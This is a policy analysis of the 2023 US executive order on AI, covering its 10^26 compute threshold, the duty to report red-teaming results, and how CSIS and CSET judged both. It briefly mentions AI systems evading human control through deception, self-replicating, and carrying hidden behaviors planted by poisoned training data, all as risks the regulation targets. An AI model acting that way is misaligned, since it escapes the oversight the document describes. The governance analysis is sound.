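# How CSIS and CSET assessed the 2023 US executive order on AI and its 2025 repeal

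## The 2023 order and the two research centers

Executive Order 14110 was a presidential directive on artificial intelligence (AI) that Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and Donald Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is 36 pages long and covers many areas of AI policy, from visas to watermarks. Unlike earlier arrangements, which were voluntary, the order required American developers of the largest AI models to tell the federal government what they were training and what their safety tests had found.

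Two research centers in Washington, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), wrote about the order when it appeared and again after its repeal. Both work mainly on national security. People in that field had many reasons to like the order, such as its provisions on visas for foreign researchers and AI tools for cyber defense, apart from its rules for the largest models. Praise for the order as a whole is therefore weak evidence of what anyone at either center thought of those rules, so their views have to be examined provision by provision.

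### Why Biden acted by executive order

Klare (2023), in *Biden Issues Executive Order on AI Safety*, traced the order to growing public anxiety about AI after the release of ChatGPT and similar programs. In the preamble, Biden warned of fraud, discrimination, disinformation, displaced workers, weaker competition and risks to national security. His administration had already taken nonbinding steps. Dougall and Ostrowski (2024), in *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?*, listed three: the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, and the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide from the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

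A statute could have done so, but Congress had not passed one. In CSIS's *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary from the week of the signing, James Lewis, Emily Benson and Michael Frank called Congress "the biggest obstacle to progress in making AI safer." They also pointed out that an executive order has the force of law only within powers that Congress has already granted. The reporting duties therefore had to rest on an existing law, and Biden's drafters chose the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president direct private industry for national defense and compel companies to give information. An order is also easy to undo, and commentators on JD Supra, a legal news site, warned while Biden was still in office that a successor could revoke his.

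The order opens with eight principles. AI should be safe and secure; the United States should promote innovation and competition, support workers, advance civil rights, protect consumers and protect privacy; and the government should manage its own use of AI well and lead abroad. In a blog post soon after the signing, CSET staff noted that each principle guides a later section and that more than 100 provisions have deadlines. Section 4, on safety and security, is the longest. The rules for frontier models, meaning the most advanced models of the day, are in the first two of its eight subsections, 4.1 and 4.2. Most of the subsections cover other subjects, including critical infrastructure, the screening of synthetic DNA, labels for AI-generated content and the release of federal data. Praise for Section 4 may therefore refer to provisions other than the frontier-model rules.

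### From a threshold to a test result

Biden's drafters were concerned about what they called *dual-use foundation models*. They defined such a model as one that is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels). It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and works across a wide range of contexts. Above all, it must perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does.

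The order listed three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception or obfuscation. The third resembles what AI safety writers call loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human oversight or correction. Safeguards that kept users from the dangerous abilities did not exempt a model from the definition.

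All of this depends on what a model can do, which its developer may not know until training is over. For the reporting duty, the drafters started with *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which a company can estimate in advance. The Secretary of Commerce was to set the exact technical conditions. Until then, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

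A company whose model would pass the threshold had to notify the government while it was planning or carrying out the training. It then had to hand over the results of its *red-teaming*, which is structured testing, often adversarial, that looks for flaws and dangerous behavior in an AI system. NIST was to write guidance for those tests, and Commerce officials would receive the notifications and results. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report where the machines were and how much computing power they had.

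The order gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports and NIST 270 days to write its guidance, so for about six months companies would have to give the government test results with no official standard for the tests. Until the guidance was ready, the order required companies to report whatever testing they had done on a short list of dangers.

As written, the order's reporting process is weakest at its last step. The order required Commerce to collect the reports but did not say what it should do if one showed poor test results. Section 4.2 required no license to train or release a model, and it gave Commerce no power to stop a model that had tested badly. CSET staff reflected this ambiguity when they described the section as a new effort to "monitor and (possibly) regulate" such models. The section also did not name an office within Commerce to read the reports. The Bureau of Industry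 and Security (BIS), an agency best known for export controls, took up the work and proposed a detailed reporting rule almost a year after the signing.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs the order |
| 28 January 2024 | Deadline for Commerce to require reports from developers and cluster owners |
| 26 July 2024 | Deadline for NIST's guidance on red-teaming |
| September 2024 | BIS proposes its detailed reporting rule |
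| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes the order |

### CSIS and CSET

CSIS is the older and much larger of the two centers. Admiral Arleigh Burke and David Abshire founded it at Georgetown in 1962, and it became independent in 1987. It now has more than 275 full-time staff, who work on defense, foreign policy, economic security and technology, and global development. According to CSIS's *Financial Information*, its money comes from individuals, private foundations, corporations and government agencies.

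AI is one of many subjects at CSIS, and its scholars mostly study it through war, trade and rivalry between states. In the months before the order, CSIS's Wadhwani AI Center published work on semiconductor supply chains, China's approach to AI and the G7's talks on AI governance. Senator Chuck Schumer launched his own AI initiative at CSIS in June 2023.

CSET has focused on AI from the start. In January 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to launch it, and filed the grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI." According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, its staff thought that national-security policymakers often cared too much about technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents. They also worried that the new center might bring on regulation too early by drawing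 attention to AI and security.

Open Philanthropy later increased its support, and CSET announced that its total funding for 2019 to 2025 had passed $100 million. In its annual report for the year of the order, CSET (2023) reported 63 full-time staff and listed Open Philanthropy's support at more than $100 million, with no other donor above $6 million.

CSET's research program gives less reason than its funding to expect that it would champion the frontier-safety provisions. Of the five lines of research in its annual report, one, called Assessment, covers the safety, testing and regulation of AI. The others cover the use of AI for national security, American competitiveness, the AI workforce, and how countries such as China build up their technology. CSET had still done some work on frontier risk, including a workshop with the AI company Google DeepMind in July 2023. Under CSET's *Funding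 Policy*, the research agenda comes from policymakers' questions and the staff's own choices, so the funding is background, and what CSET people wrote about the order has to be read on its own.

Dewey Murdick directed CSET in 2023. CSET announced that Helen Toner, a founding team member who had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy, succeeded him in September 2025. The center's work after the repeal therefore falls under both directors.

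### What they published, and in whose name

CSIS's *Ethics & Accountability* describes the center's scholars as independent and rules out lobbying, so a signed CSIS commentary is best read as the view of the people who signed it. The commentary by Lewis, Benson and Frank dates from 30 or 31 October 2023, because the order was already out and the British government's AI Safety Summit, which opened on 1 November, was still to come "later this week." Lewis directed CSIS's program on strategic technologies, Benson directed its project on trade and technology, and Frank was a senior fellow at the Wadhwani Center, its AI program.

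They worked fast and misattributed a quotation as a result. The sentence they quote as the order's reporting requirement does not appear in section 4.2 and seems to come from the White House fact sheet, which they mention elsewhere in the piece. A fact sheet leaves out most technical detail, so a gap in the commentary may mean only that the three had not yet worked through the full text.

CSET staff produced more work, in more formats. The blog post already mentioned, *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO: Ensuring Safe and Secure AI*, deals most directly with the frontier-safety provisions. It dates from the first weeks after the order, when nearly all the deadlines were still ahead. The CSET staff who wrote it summarize Section 4 and then give their reactions, warning that these "do not, necessarily, represent CSET’s point of view as an organization." A companion post covers DNA screening and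 biological risk.

CSET also built a tracker, a table of the order's provisions with deadlines that lists what each agency had to do and by when. Kinoshita, Koslosky and Baker (2024) present it in *The Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* alongside the center's other work on the order, including a public event that reviewed the first 90 days. The tracker records tasks without evaluating them, and its data run to 3 May 2024.

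Formal comments to agencies carry more weight, because CSET submitted them under its own name. They come nearest to an institutional position. There were three by May 2024:

- one to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, on its draft guidance for agencies that use AI (section 10 of the order);
- one to the Department of Homeland Security on visas for skilled workers and students (section 5.1);
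- one to NIST, from CSET's Assessment and CyberAI teams, on 2 February 2024 (sections 4.1, 4.5 and 11).

None of the three addressed section 4.2, which contains the compute threshold and the reporting duties. CSET's early record on those provisions consists of what its staff wrote under a disclaimer. But BIS had not yet proposed its rule, so it had not yet asked for public comment on one.

The last category is interviews and opinion pieces, several of which CSET collected on its site. Toner spoke to *TIME*, Heather Frase to GovCIO, and Lauren Kahn to the *New York Times* before the order was out. Steph Batalis wrote in *Foreign Policy* about chatbots and biological weapons, and Emelia Probasco and Murdick wrote in *TIME* about lessons for AI regulation from how the military handles dangerous technology. These are the individual views of the people named, including Murdick, even though he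 ran CSET.

### Four ways to treat a provision

Sorting the writers' treatment of each provision into four kinds is useful because their writings are so mixed that counting favorable and unfavorable remarks would mislead.

Staff at either center may have *supported* a provision, meaning they said it was a good idea, as CSET staff did when they were "excited to see" a pilot project on using AI to find weaknesses in government software. They may have *criticized it with a remedy*, as CSET staff did when they argued that the compute threshold would miss some risky models and proposed that Commerce also consider other factors. They may have *described* it without judging it, as the same CSET post does with the reporting of computing clusters. Or they may have *not mentioned* it, as with computing clusters in the CSIS commentary.

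CSET criticized the threshold for deciding which models must be reported, but the better test it wanted would have kept the reporting requirement in altered form. Readers often mistake this kind of criticism for opposition. NetChoice, a coalition of trade associations and technology firms, did oppose the order, condemning it as a "red tape wishlist" in a press release that Lewis, Benson and Frank quote. Neither the CSIS commentary nor the CSET post on Section 4 opposes any of the order's frontier-safety provisions.

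Silence is the hardest of the four to interpret. The three CSIS authors covered the whole order, as well as Congress and the G7, in one short commentary. They had to leave out most of the order's contents, so we can infer little from any single omission. The CSET staff chose the narrower task of going through Section 4 piece by piece, so lack of room is a less convincing explanation for anything they left out of it.

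## The compute threshold that decided who had to report

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set the reporting thresholds in section 4.2(b). A developer had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. For a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. The owner of a computing cluster had to report it if the machines were in one data center, network links faster than 100 gigabits a second connected them, and the cluster could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second for AI training.

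These figures were temporary. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, define lasting conditions, and then update them "as needed on a regular basis." It did not specify what should prompt an update. The Bureau of Industry and Security published its proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, in September 2024, but Trump revoked the order before the agency had finalized the rule, so the temporary figures applied until the revocation.

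### What the numbers amount to

As a rule of thumb, researchers estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The factor is six because, for each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model processes the token, and about four more when the training algorithm calculates how to adjust the parameter.

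GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, is a good check on the rule. It has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 3.15 × 10^23 operations. Morrison Foerster's client alert *The AI Executive Order* gives the published figure as 3.14 × 10^23, about 1/318 of the threshold.

A model with a trillion parameters reaches the threshold of 10^26 operations at about 17 trillion tokens, and would probably have been trained on somewhat more. Lohn (2023), in the CSET paper *Scaling AI*, applied the ratio of data to parameters that Google researchers had found to get the most out of a given computing budget. He calculated that a trillion-parameter model would use 1.27 × 10^26 operations, which corresponds to about 21 trillion tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters, which still satisfies the order's "tens of billions," would need some 240 trillion tokens to reach the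 threshold, so in practice the threshold was a rule for very large models.

The threshold also applied only to companies that could spend heavily on training, though estimates of the cost vary. At the cloud prices Lohn used, 10^26 operations cost about $510 million, or roughly a third of that on a long-term contract. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put the cost at only $70 million, but they assumed newer chips at a rental price they call optimistic.

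A cluster at the limit of 10^20 operations a second would need a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations. No cluster runs at its theoretical peak for long, however. Lohn assumed that Nvidia's A100 chip performs 163 trillion operations a second, compared with its peak of 312 trillion. At that fraction of peak speed, the same job takes about 22 days. At peak speed, the cluster would pass the biological threshold of 10^23 operations in 17 minutes.

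Morrison Foerster's attorneys calculated that a cluster would reach the limit with around 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. They used Nvidia's advertised speed for 16-bit arithmetic, the number format usual in training, which relies on a technique for skipping zeros. Without that technique the chip is about half as fast, so a cluster would need about 100,000 to reach the limit. The order did not specify which speed to use. The attorneys also expected some companies to build models and clusters just below the thresholds, as Nvidia had designed chips to fall just below American export limits. The comparison is apt because, as Arnold & Porter's *Expansive Reporting Requirements on AI Technologies* (2023) pointed out, the interim conditions used the same sort of processing-speed measure as the chip controls.

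### Whether any model crossed the line

No publicly known model had crossed the threshold when Biden signed the order. The best candidate was GPT-4, whose training compute OpenAI had kept secret. Lohn estimated that compute from the $100 million OpenAI said it had spent. Depending on the discount, that sum would have bought between 24 and 69 million hours of chip time, enough for between 1.43 × 10^25 and 4.06 × 10^25 operations.

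| Model | Training operations | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 318 times below |
| GPT-4, Lohn's low estimate | 1.43 × 10^25 | 7 times below |
| GPT-4, Lohn's high estimate | 4.06 × 10^25 | 2.5 times below |
| Trillion-parameter model on Lohn's assumptions | 1.27 × 10^26 | 27 percent above |

A Biden administration official said the threshold was set to exclude current models but cover the next generation, according to a *TIME* report cited by Morrison Foerster's attorneys. Heim and Koessler say the compute used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, a developer would have reached the threshold between 8 and 17 months after GPT-4's release in March 2023, so by August 2024 at the latest. Lohn doubted the pace would hold, because growth among the very largest models already seemed to be slowing.

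Lohn's doubt looks justified at first. According to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations as of July 2024, although one biology model had passed 10^23 by an outside estimate. The lack of public reports proves little, since a company could have notified Commerce of a planned model without telling anyone else.

Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the model most likely to have crossed the threshold before the repeal. Outside estimates put its training compute several times above 10^26 operations. xAI released it in February 2025, four weeks after Trump revoked the order, but Musk had announced in early January that the main training run was complete. The reporting requirement covered models still in training, so if those estimates are right, xAI was required to notify the Commerce Department while the order was in force.

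### CSET's criticism

CSIS's commentary, which its authors wrote within days of the signing, does not mention the threshold.

In a blog post on Section 4, CSET staff criticized the threshold for applying the reporting duty to models beyond the current cutting edge instead of models that posed a given level of risk. They knew of no company or model that met the 10^26 test, and thought "risky" models probably existed well below it. They thought Commerce would have to decide clearly what it was looking for when it set the lasting conditions, and would probably need to consider more than compute. They suggested a model's performance on benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and its integration into society. They added that whichever office received the reports would need the resources to evaluate them.

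The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model depends on dangerous abilities, so the drafters did have risk in mind, but the compute threshold decided who had to report. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations that could guide an amateur through making a weapon would have met the definition, yet under the interim thresholds its developer would not have had to report it. CSET staff inferred from the order that the administration wanted to capture models breaking new ground, which fits the threshold much better than the definition.

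Morrison Foerster's attorneys also noticed that the required disclosures concern dual-use foundation models, while the threshold refers only to operations. They guessed that the drafters assumed any model above the threshold would be a dual-use foundation model. That assumption is doubtful for biology, because a model that predicts the properties of proteins could pass 10^23 operations with fewer than the tens of billions of parameters in the definition, and it would hardly be useful "across a wide range of contexts," as the definition also requires.

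The remedy was already within Commerce's power. The order let the Secretary define "technical conditions" and did not restrict them to compute, so benchmark scores would have qualified. Integration into society is harder to fit in, because the number of people who use a model is not obviously a technical condition and nobody knows it before release. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* raises the same timing objection to user numbers and "demonstrated impact" in general, and adds that they track a model's performance less closely than compute does. Benchmarks have a milder timing problem, because a developer needs at least a partly trained model to run them on. The order required notice while a company was still planning, so neither measure could have replaced compute, but both could have brought in models that compute had missed. CSET staff, who objected to relying on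 compute "alone," seem to have had something like that in mind.

In *Regulating the AI Frontier*, Toner, then CSET's director of strategy, and Fist judge that regulating models at or beyond the cutting edge is more feasible than regulating models above a certain level of risk. The staff post draws the same distinction but lists the focus on the cutting edge as a shortcoming. Toner and Fist reason that nobody knows where increasingly advanced general-purpose models are heading, so governments should begin by getting a better view of them. The paper gives their own conclusions from workshops on frontier regulation that CSET ran in the summer of 2023 with the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. It does not discuss the order.

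Toner and Fist still thought compute would not be a complete solution in the long run. New methods might need less of it, and strict rules would give developers a reason to count it creatively. They compared this with the American requirement that banks report transactions above $10,000, which has led people to split large sums into smaller ones. Besides benchmarks and integration into society, they suggested considering the money or energy used in development. A regulator could set a very high compute threshold and use the other criteria to cover more models, or it could start by covering many models and let companies earn exemptions. Biden's stopgap had a very high threshold but none of the additional criteria.

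### Is compute a good measure at all?

Heim and Koessler, who were then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, concede most of what critics say about compute as a measure of risk. More compute lowers a model's error on the data (its loss), which usually makes the model more capable, and more capable models usually pose greater risk. All of these relationships are imprecise, and they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

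They defend the compute threshold because a company can estimate compute before it starts training, and a cloud provider can verify the figure without seeing the model's design. A developer that cuts compute to escape the rule will generally get a weaker model, whereas one that wants to look harmless on a capability test can choose which tests to run. They therefore want compute to serve as an initial filter for models that deserve scrutiny, with tests of dangerous abilities then determining which safeguards a developer must adopt. They approve of the order because it attached reporting duties to the compute threshold and left the choice of safeguards open.

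This answers the complaint that 10^26 operations is not itself dangerous, but it is a weaker answer to the CSET staff's worry about risky models below the threshold. A filter that catches a harmless model wastes some effort, but if it misses a dangerous one, that model never reaches the tests that would have exposed it. Heim and Koessler accept that a high threshold may miss risky models, and they classify the order's threshold as above the frontier of the day, the highest of three options (the others are at the frontier and below it). *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute thresholds for registration duties by arguing that the main drawback of catching too many models is extra paperwork. If so, that favors a threshold well below the one Biden chose.

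The best-known criticism of the policy came from Sara Hooker, who headed the AI developer Cohere's research lab (Cohere, *The Limits of Thresholds*). In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argued that nobody had justified 10^26 over any other number, that researchers are poor at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and that governments had not specified how to count operations. Her main argument was that the link between compute and performance was changing fast. She cited small models that beat much larger ones, such as Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which outperformed Falcon with 180 billion.

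Those examples compare models by parameters, but the order counted operations. A small model trained on enough data can use more compute than a large one, which is why Lohn calls compute a better basis for comparison. Hooker's Falcon example still holds when measured in compute. By the token counts their developers reported, 15 trillion for Llama 3 and 3.5 trillion for Falcon, Llama 3, the smaller model, used about a fifth of the compute and still performed better. Both models are far below 10^26 operations, so the comparison shows that efficiency varies a great deal but not what happens near the threshold.

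Hooker proposed two changes. The first was a threshold that adjusts automatically, set at a percentile of the models released each year. This would have kept up with the field, but it would always have covered the most advanced models, however safe or dangerous they were, which is what CSET staff disliked about the original. The second, a risk index built from several measures, is much closer to what CSET staff asked for. Heim and Koessler complained that Hooker lacked nuance about what thresholds are for and described the existing rules inaccurately, but they largely agreed with her that the number needs revising. They wanted officials to review it at least every couple of months. They also recognized that revising it is awkward because better algorithms are a reason both to lower the threshold, since less compute then achieves the same ability, and to raise it, since more small developers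 come within its reach.

Since then, the more serious problem for the threshold has been the improvements developers make to a model after its main training run. In 2024 Heim and Koessler cited estimates that such improvements were worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations would perform like one at the order's threshold. They expected the gains to remain too small for a model to skip several generations. Evidence that CSET had published a few months earlier may cast doubt on that expectation. Lohn found that raising spending tenfold, from $10 million to $100 million, lifted the success rate on a set of programming problems from about 64 to 74 percent. A system that made cleverer use of GPT-4 had already reached 94.4 percent on a closely related test. Matching that score through scaling alone would have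 cost over a quadrillion dollars.

Developers have since learned to improve answers by using more compute when a model runs, for instance by letting it reason at length. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could stop compute thresholds from working, since a model below the threshold might match those above it if given enough extra compute. Counting that compute would be difficult because the total depends on how each customer uses the model. However, the paper notes that a model of GPT-4's level might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times the usual running compute.

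*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes two other ways around the threshold: distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and fine-tuning, which typically takes under 1 percent of the original compute. Researchers disagree about how much ability survives distillation. Lohn recounts that Stanford researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on a few hundred dollars' worth of ChatGPT's outputs and claimed comparable performance, but others found that it had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style. Later work narrowed the performance gap again.

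While small models have grown more capable, a growing number of large ones have been on track to exceed the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, projects tens to hundreds by 2030. Although no models met the threshold in 2023, enough would soon have done so to overwhelm a small office at Commerce. CSET staff had complained about the models the threshold would miss but had not raised this problem, though the properly resourced office they called for would have helped with it.

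The staff's main point is now widely shared. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, acknowledges in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that a compute threshold can miss small models with harmful abilities and overwhelm evaluators with large harmless ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes avoiding the problem by regulating the large companies that build the most powerful models, as American regulators already do in finance and insurance.

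### Where 10^26 survives in law

The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes the order as the first working example of a compute threshold. Lawmakers elsewhere copied the idea. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, uses a threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's figure. It is also more flexible, because a company above the threshold may try to show that its model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission may designate models below it by other criteria, including their capabilities and number of users. CSET staff had asked Commerce to consider similar criteria.

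In the United States, the 10^26 threshold outlasted the order. The AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule from Biden's last days in office, used it until the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill with a compute threshold, but a year later he signed SB 53, which uses almost the order's wording to define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. SB 53 also counts the compute a developer uses for later fine-tuning, which Heim and Koessler had advised against as impractical, and reserves the heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, also used 10^26, alongside a minimum training cost of $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that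 brought it closer to California's law.

At the federal level, Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 instead sets up a voluntary framework with no licensing or preclearance, as Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) explains. Officials are to use classified benchmarks of cyber abilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. CSET staff had recommended benchmarks, among other measures, in 2023. But officials cannot benchmark a model before it exists. The framework gives the government access for up to 30 days before a developer's planned release to other trusted partners, whereas Biden's order required developers to give notice while they were still planning the training.

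## The duty to report to the government

Section 4.2(a) of the order required reports from companies building dual-use foundation models, or showing an intent to build one, and from anyone who owned a very large computing cluster. Model developers had to report "on an ongoing basis," so the government could follow a model from the planning of its training to the testing of the finished product.

### What companies had to hand over

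A developer had to describe any training under way or planned and report the physical and digital security around it. In the White House text, that security is meant to protect the "integrity" of the training, which suggests that the drafters had sabotage in mind. For example, an intruder who alters the training data may be able to plant a hidden behavior in the finished model.

The developer also had to report who owned the model's *weights* (its parameters), who possessed them and how it protected them. The owner and the possessor may differ, as when a developer keeps its weights on another firm's servers. The weights are stored in files, and anyone who steals a copy can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards.

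Companies also had to report the results of red-teaming and what they had done to meet safety objectives, such as fixing weaknesses that the tests had exposed. Until NIST's guidance was ready, they had to report on whether a model made biological weapons easier for non-state actors to obtain, could find and exploit software flaws, could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and could replicate itself or spread. This interim duty covered only tests that a company "has conducted." The section did not directly order companies to run tests, so a developer that had never tested for self-replication would have had no result to send.

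Cluster owners had to report only the location and power of each cluster, not what they used it for. This information would still have helped Commerce check on developers. A training run large enough to report needs a very large cluster, so Commerce would have known where to look for unreported models.

### A safety rule under a defense law

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, after the Korean War began and the emergency powers of the Second World War lapsed. It gave the president broad control over industry, including the power to fix wages and cap prices. According to Morrison Foerster, Congress has since reauthorized it 53 times.

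The order relied on Section 705, one of the act's milder powers, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the act. Congress specified that this includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The power had already been delegated to BIS, which regularly used it to survey important industries. A power to gather information does not include the power to stop a company from releasing a model, which helps explain why the order gave officials so few ways to act on a worrying report.

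Whether even collecting the information was lawful depends on what counts as national defense under the Defense Production Act. The act's definition covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity," as well as emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Morrison Foerster's attorneys set out the definition but left open whether the compelled disclosures fit it. Analysts at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, read it narrowly and pointed out that earlier presidents had used the act for tangible supply and production crises. They concluded that Biden had no statutory authority for parts of the order, and they worried about the precedent of using a production law to regulate AI.

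BIS explained most fully why it wanted the reports when it proposed its detailed reporting rule (Federal Register, 2024). The agency argued that makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI, and that dual-use foundation models could greatly improve their products. Officials therefore needed to know how many companies were building such models and whether the government should stimulate their development. They needed test results because an unreliable model inside a weapon could cause a fatal accident. They also needed details of companies' security because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model that the armed forces relied on. The government also had to prepare for the possibility that adversaries might use the models, for instance to develop weapons.

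Most of this treats AI models as supplies that the armed forces or their contractors might buy, a natural subject for a study of the defense industry. The last point fits that subject less well, because testing whether a chatbot could help a terrorist grow a pathogen provides little information about what American industry can supply. BIS connected the two by arguing that the results would show whether the country needed to invest in countering the danger. The definition's mention of homeland security helps BIS's case. The use was new, as the Mercatus argument from history shows, but that does not make it unlawful.

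The harder problem is that BIS wanted a permanent system. It called this an "ongoing assessment of the AI industry," but regular reports with no end date look more like regulation than a study. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the requirements but urged Congress to put them on a firmer basis by authorizing them explicitly. Congress did not do so before Trump revoked the order, and the legal argument remained unsettled.

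### The 2024 survey and the proposed rule

BIS first demanded information on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, by sending a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. Section 705 forbids officials to publish such answers unless the president finds that secrecy would harm the national defense, so the public learned very little about what the companies said.

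The rule BIS proposed on 11 September 2024 would have made the survey recurring. It would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under American law (including their foreign branches) and anyone located in the United States. BIS noted that "company" could include a university. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them technology companies with ample resources.

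BIS kept the threshold of 10^26 operations for models and planned a separate survey for those trained mainly on biological data. It made larger changes to the definition of a cluster, raising the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits a second and dropping the requirement that the machines be in a single data center. BIS also specified that owners should calculate a cluster's speed without the technique for skipping zeros, which settled the order's ambiguity in favor of the higher limit, about 100,000 H100 chips.

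A company above either threshold would have followed this schedule:

| Step | Timing |
|---|---|
| Email BIS about any reportable training run or cluster, including those planned for the next six months | 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January |
| Answer the questions BIS sends in reply | Within 30 days |
| Correct an incomplete notification or answer | Within 14 days |
| Answer requests for clarification | Within 7 days, unless BIS grants an extension |
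| Confirm that there is nothing new to report | Each of the next seven quarters |

A company that trained one very large model and then stopped would have had to keep reporting to BIS for almost two more years. BIS estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours per company if 15 companies had to report.

BIS planned to ask about the subjects in the order (training, weights and red-teaming) and added "other information" about a model's safety and reliability or about risks to national security. In its explanation of the rule, BIS presented this addition as something the order already required, but section 4.2(a) contains no such item. BIS also reserved the right to ask about matters outside the list. Together, these provisions would have let officials ask almost anything about a large model. That might have made the reports more useful, but it also gave critics of the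 legal basis a better argument.

The Bureau of Industry and Security said the information would be vital for ensuring that AI met "stringent standards for safety and reliability." The rule set no such standards. Officials would have learned how a model had performed, but what performance was good enough would have had to be decided separately.

Business groups asked for less reporting, while AI policy groups asked for more. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) thought BIS had not justified quarterly reports and recommended annual ones. That would have cut the paperwork, but AI companies can plan and train a model within a year, so officials might have learned of some models only after they were finished. In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommended a voluntary reporting channel for individual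 employees and outside parties, who might know of something that a company had left out.

Neither CSIS nor CSET seems to have published a comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, though the government's docket may contain one. The team behind AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies maintained by CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, marked the proposal as an editors' pick, which means the team found it especially important or interesting, not necessarily that they approved of it.

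A few months earlier, CSET analysts Feldgoise and Dohmen had commented on a different BIS proposal, about the foreign customers of cloud companies. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, they supported checks on customers' identity but advised BIS to delay the provisions on monitoring AI models until allies had agreed to similar rules. Their concern about allies applies less to the September rule, which mostly covered American developers, so their advice is a poor guide to what they would have said about it.

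The quarterly reports never began, because the rule was still a proposal when Trump revoked the order. The revocation removed Biden's instruction to collect the information, but it left the Defense Production Act in place.

### CSIS and the charge of "mission creep"

In the CSIS commentary, Lewis, Benson and Frank predicted that companies would resist the duty and claim that it would leak their trade secrets. They did not endorse this complaint, and in the same sentence they argued in the policy's favor that it would encourage developers "to consider more seriously the net effects of their products." This is limited support, because the benefit comes from companies reconsidering their products, which they might do even if no official read their reports.

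They also said that the section showed a growing "mission creep" in the administration's economic security agenda, which was merging economic and trade policy with national security. "Mission creep" is usually a criticism, but they added that in a more decentralized and digital world this "may prove prescient over time." They did not explain why. Perhaps they meant that a technology like AI can be both a commercial product and a security risk, so a government that treats it as both may turn out to have been ahead of its time.

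BIS's later defense of its rule fits the description in the CSIS commentary well. The agency cited a passage of the Defense Production Act that links national defense to the international competitiveness of American industry, and used that link to justify asking companies about safety tests. It had little choice, because Biden's drafters had based the duty on a law about defense production, and a safety measure under that law also had to serve an industrial purpose. Some of the mission creep therefore came from Congress's failure to pass an AI safety law, a failure the commentary laments elsewhere.

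Their discussion covers only notification and test results, not the security of model weights. This omission is surprising from specialists in technology and trade, since the theft of American technology is a central concern of both fields, but they may simply have been working from the fact sheet. They asked how the government would enforce the order, and thought it would need the companies' cooperation. Even a compulsory duty would have required cooperation, because officials would have depended on developers to describe their own models honestly.

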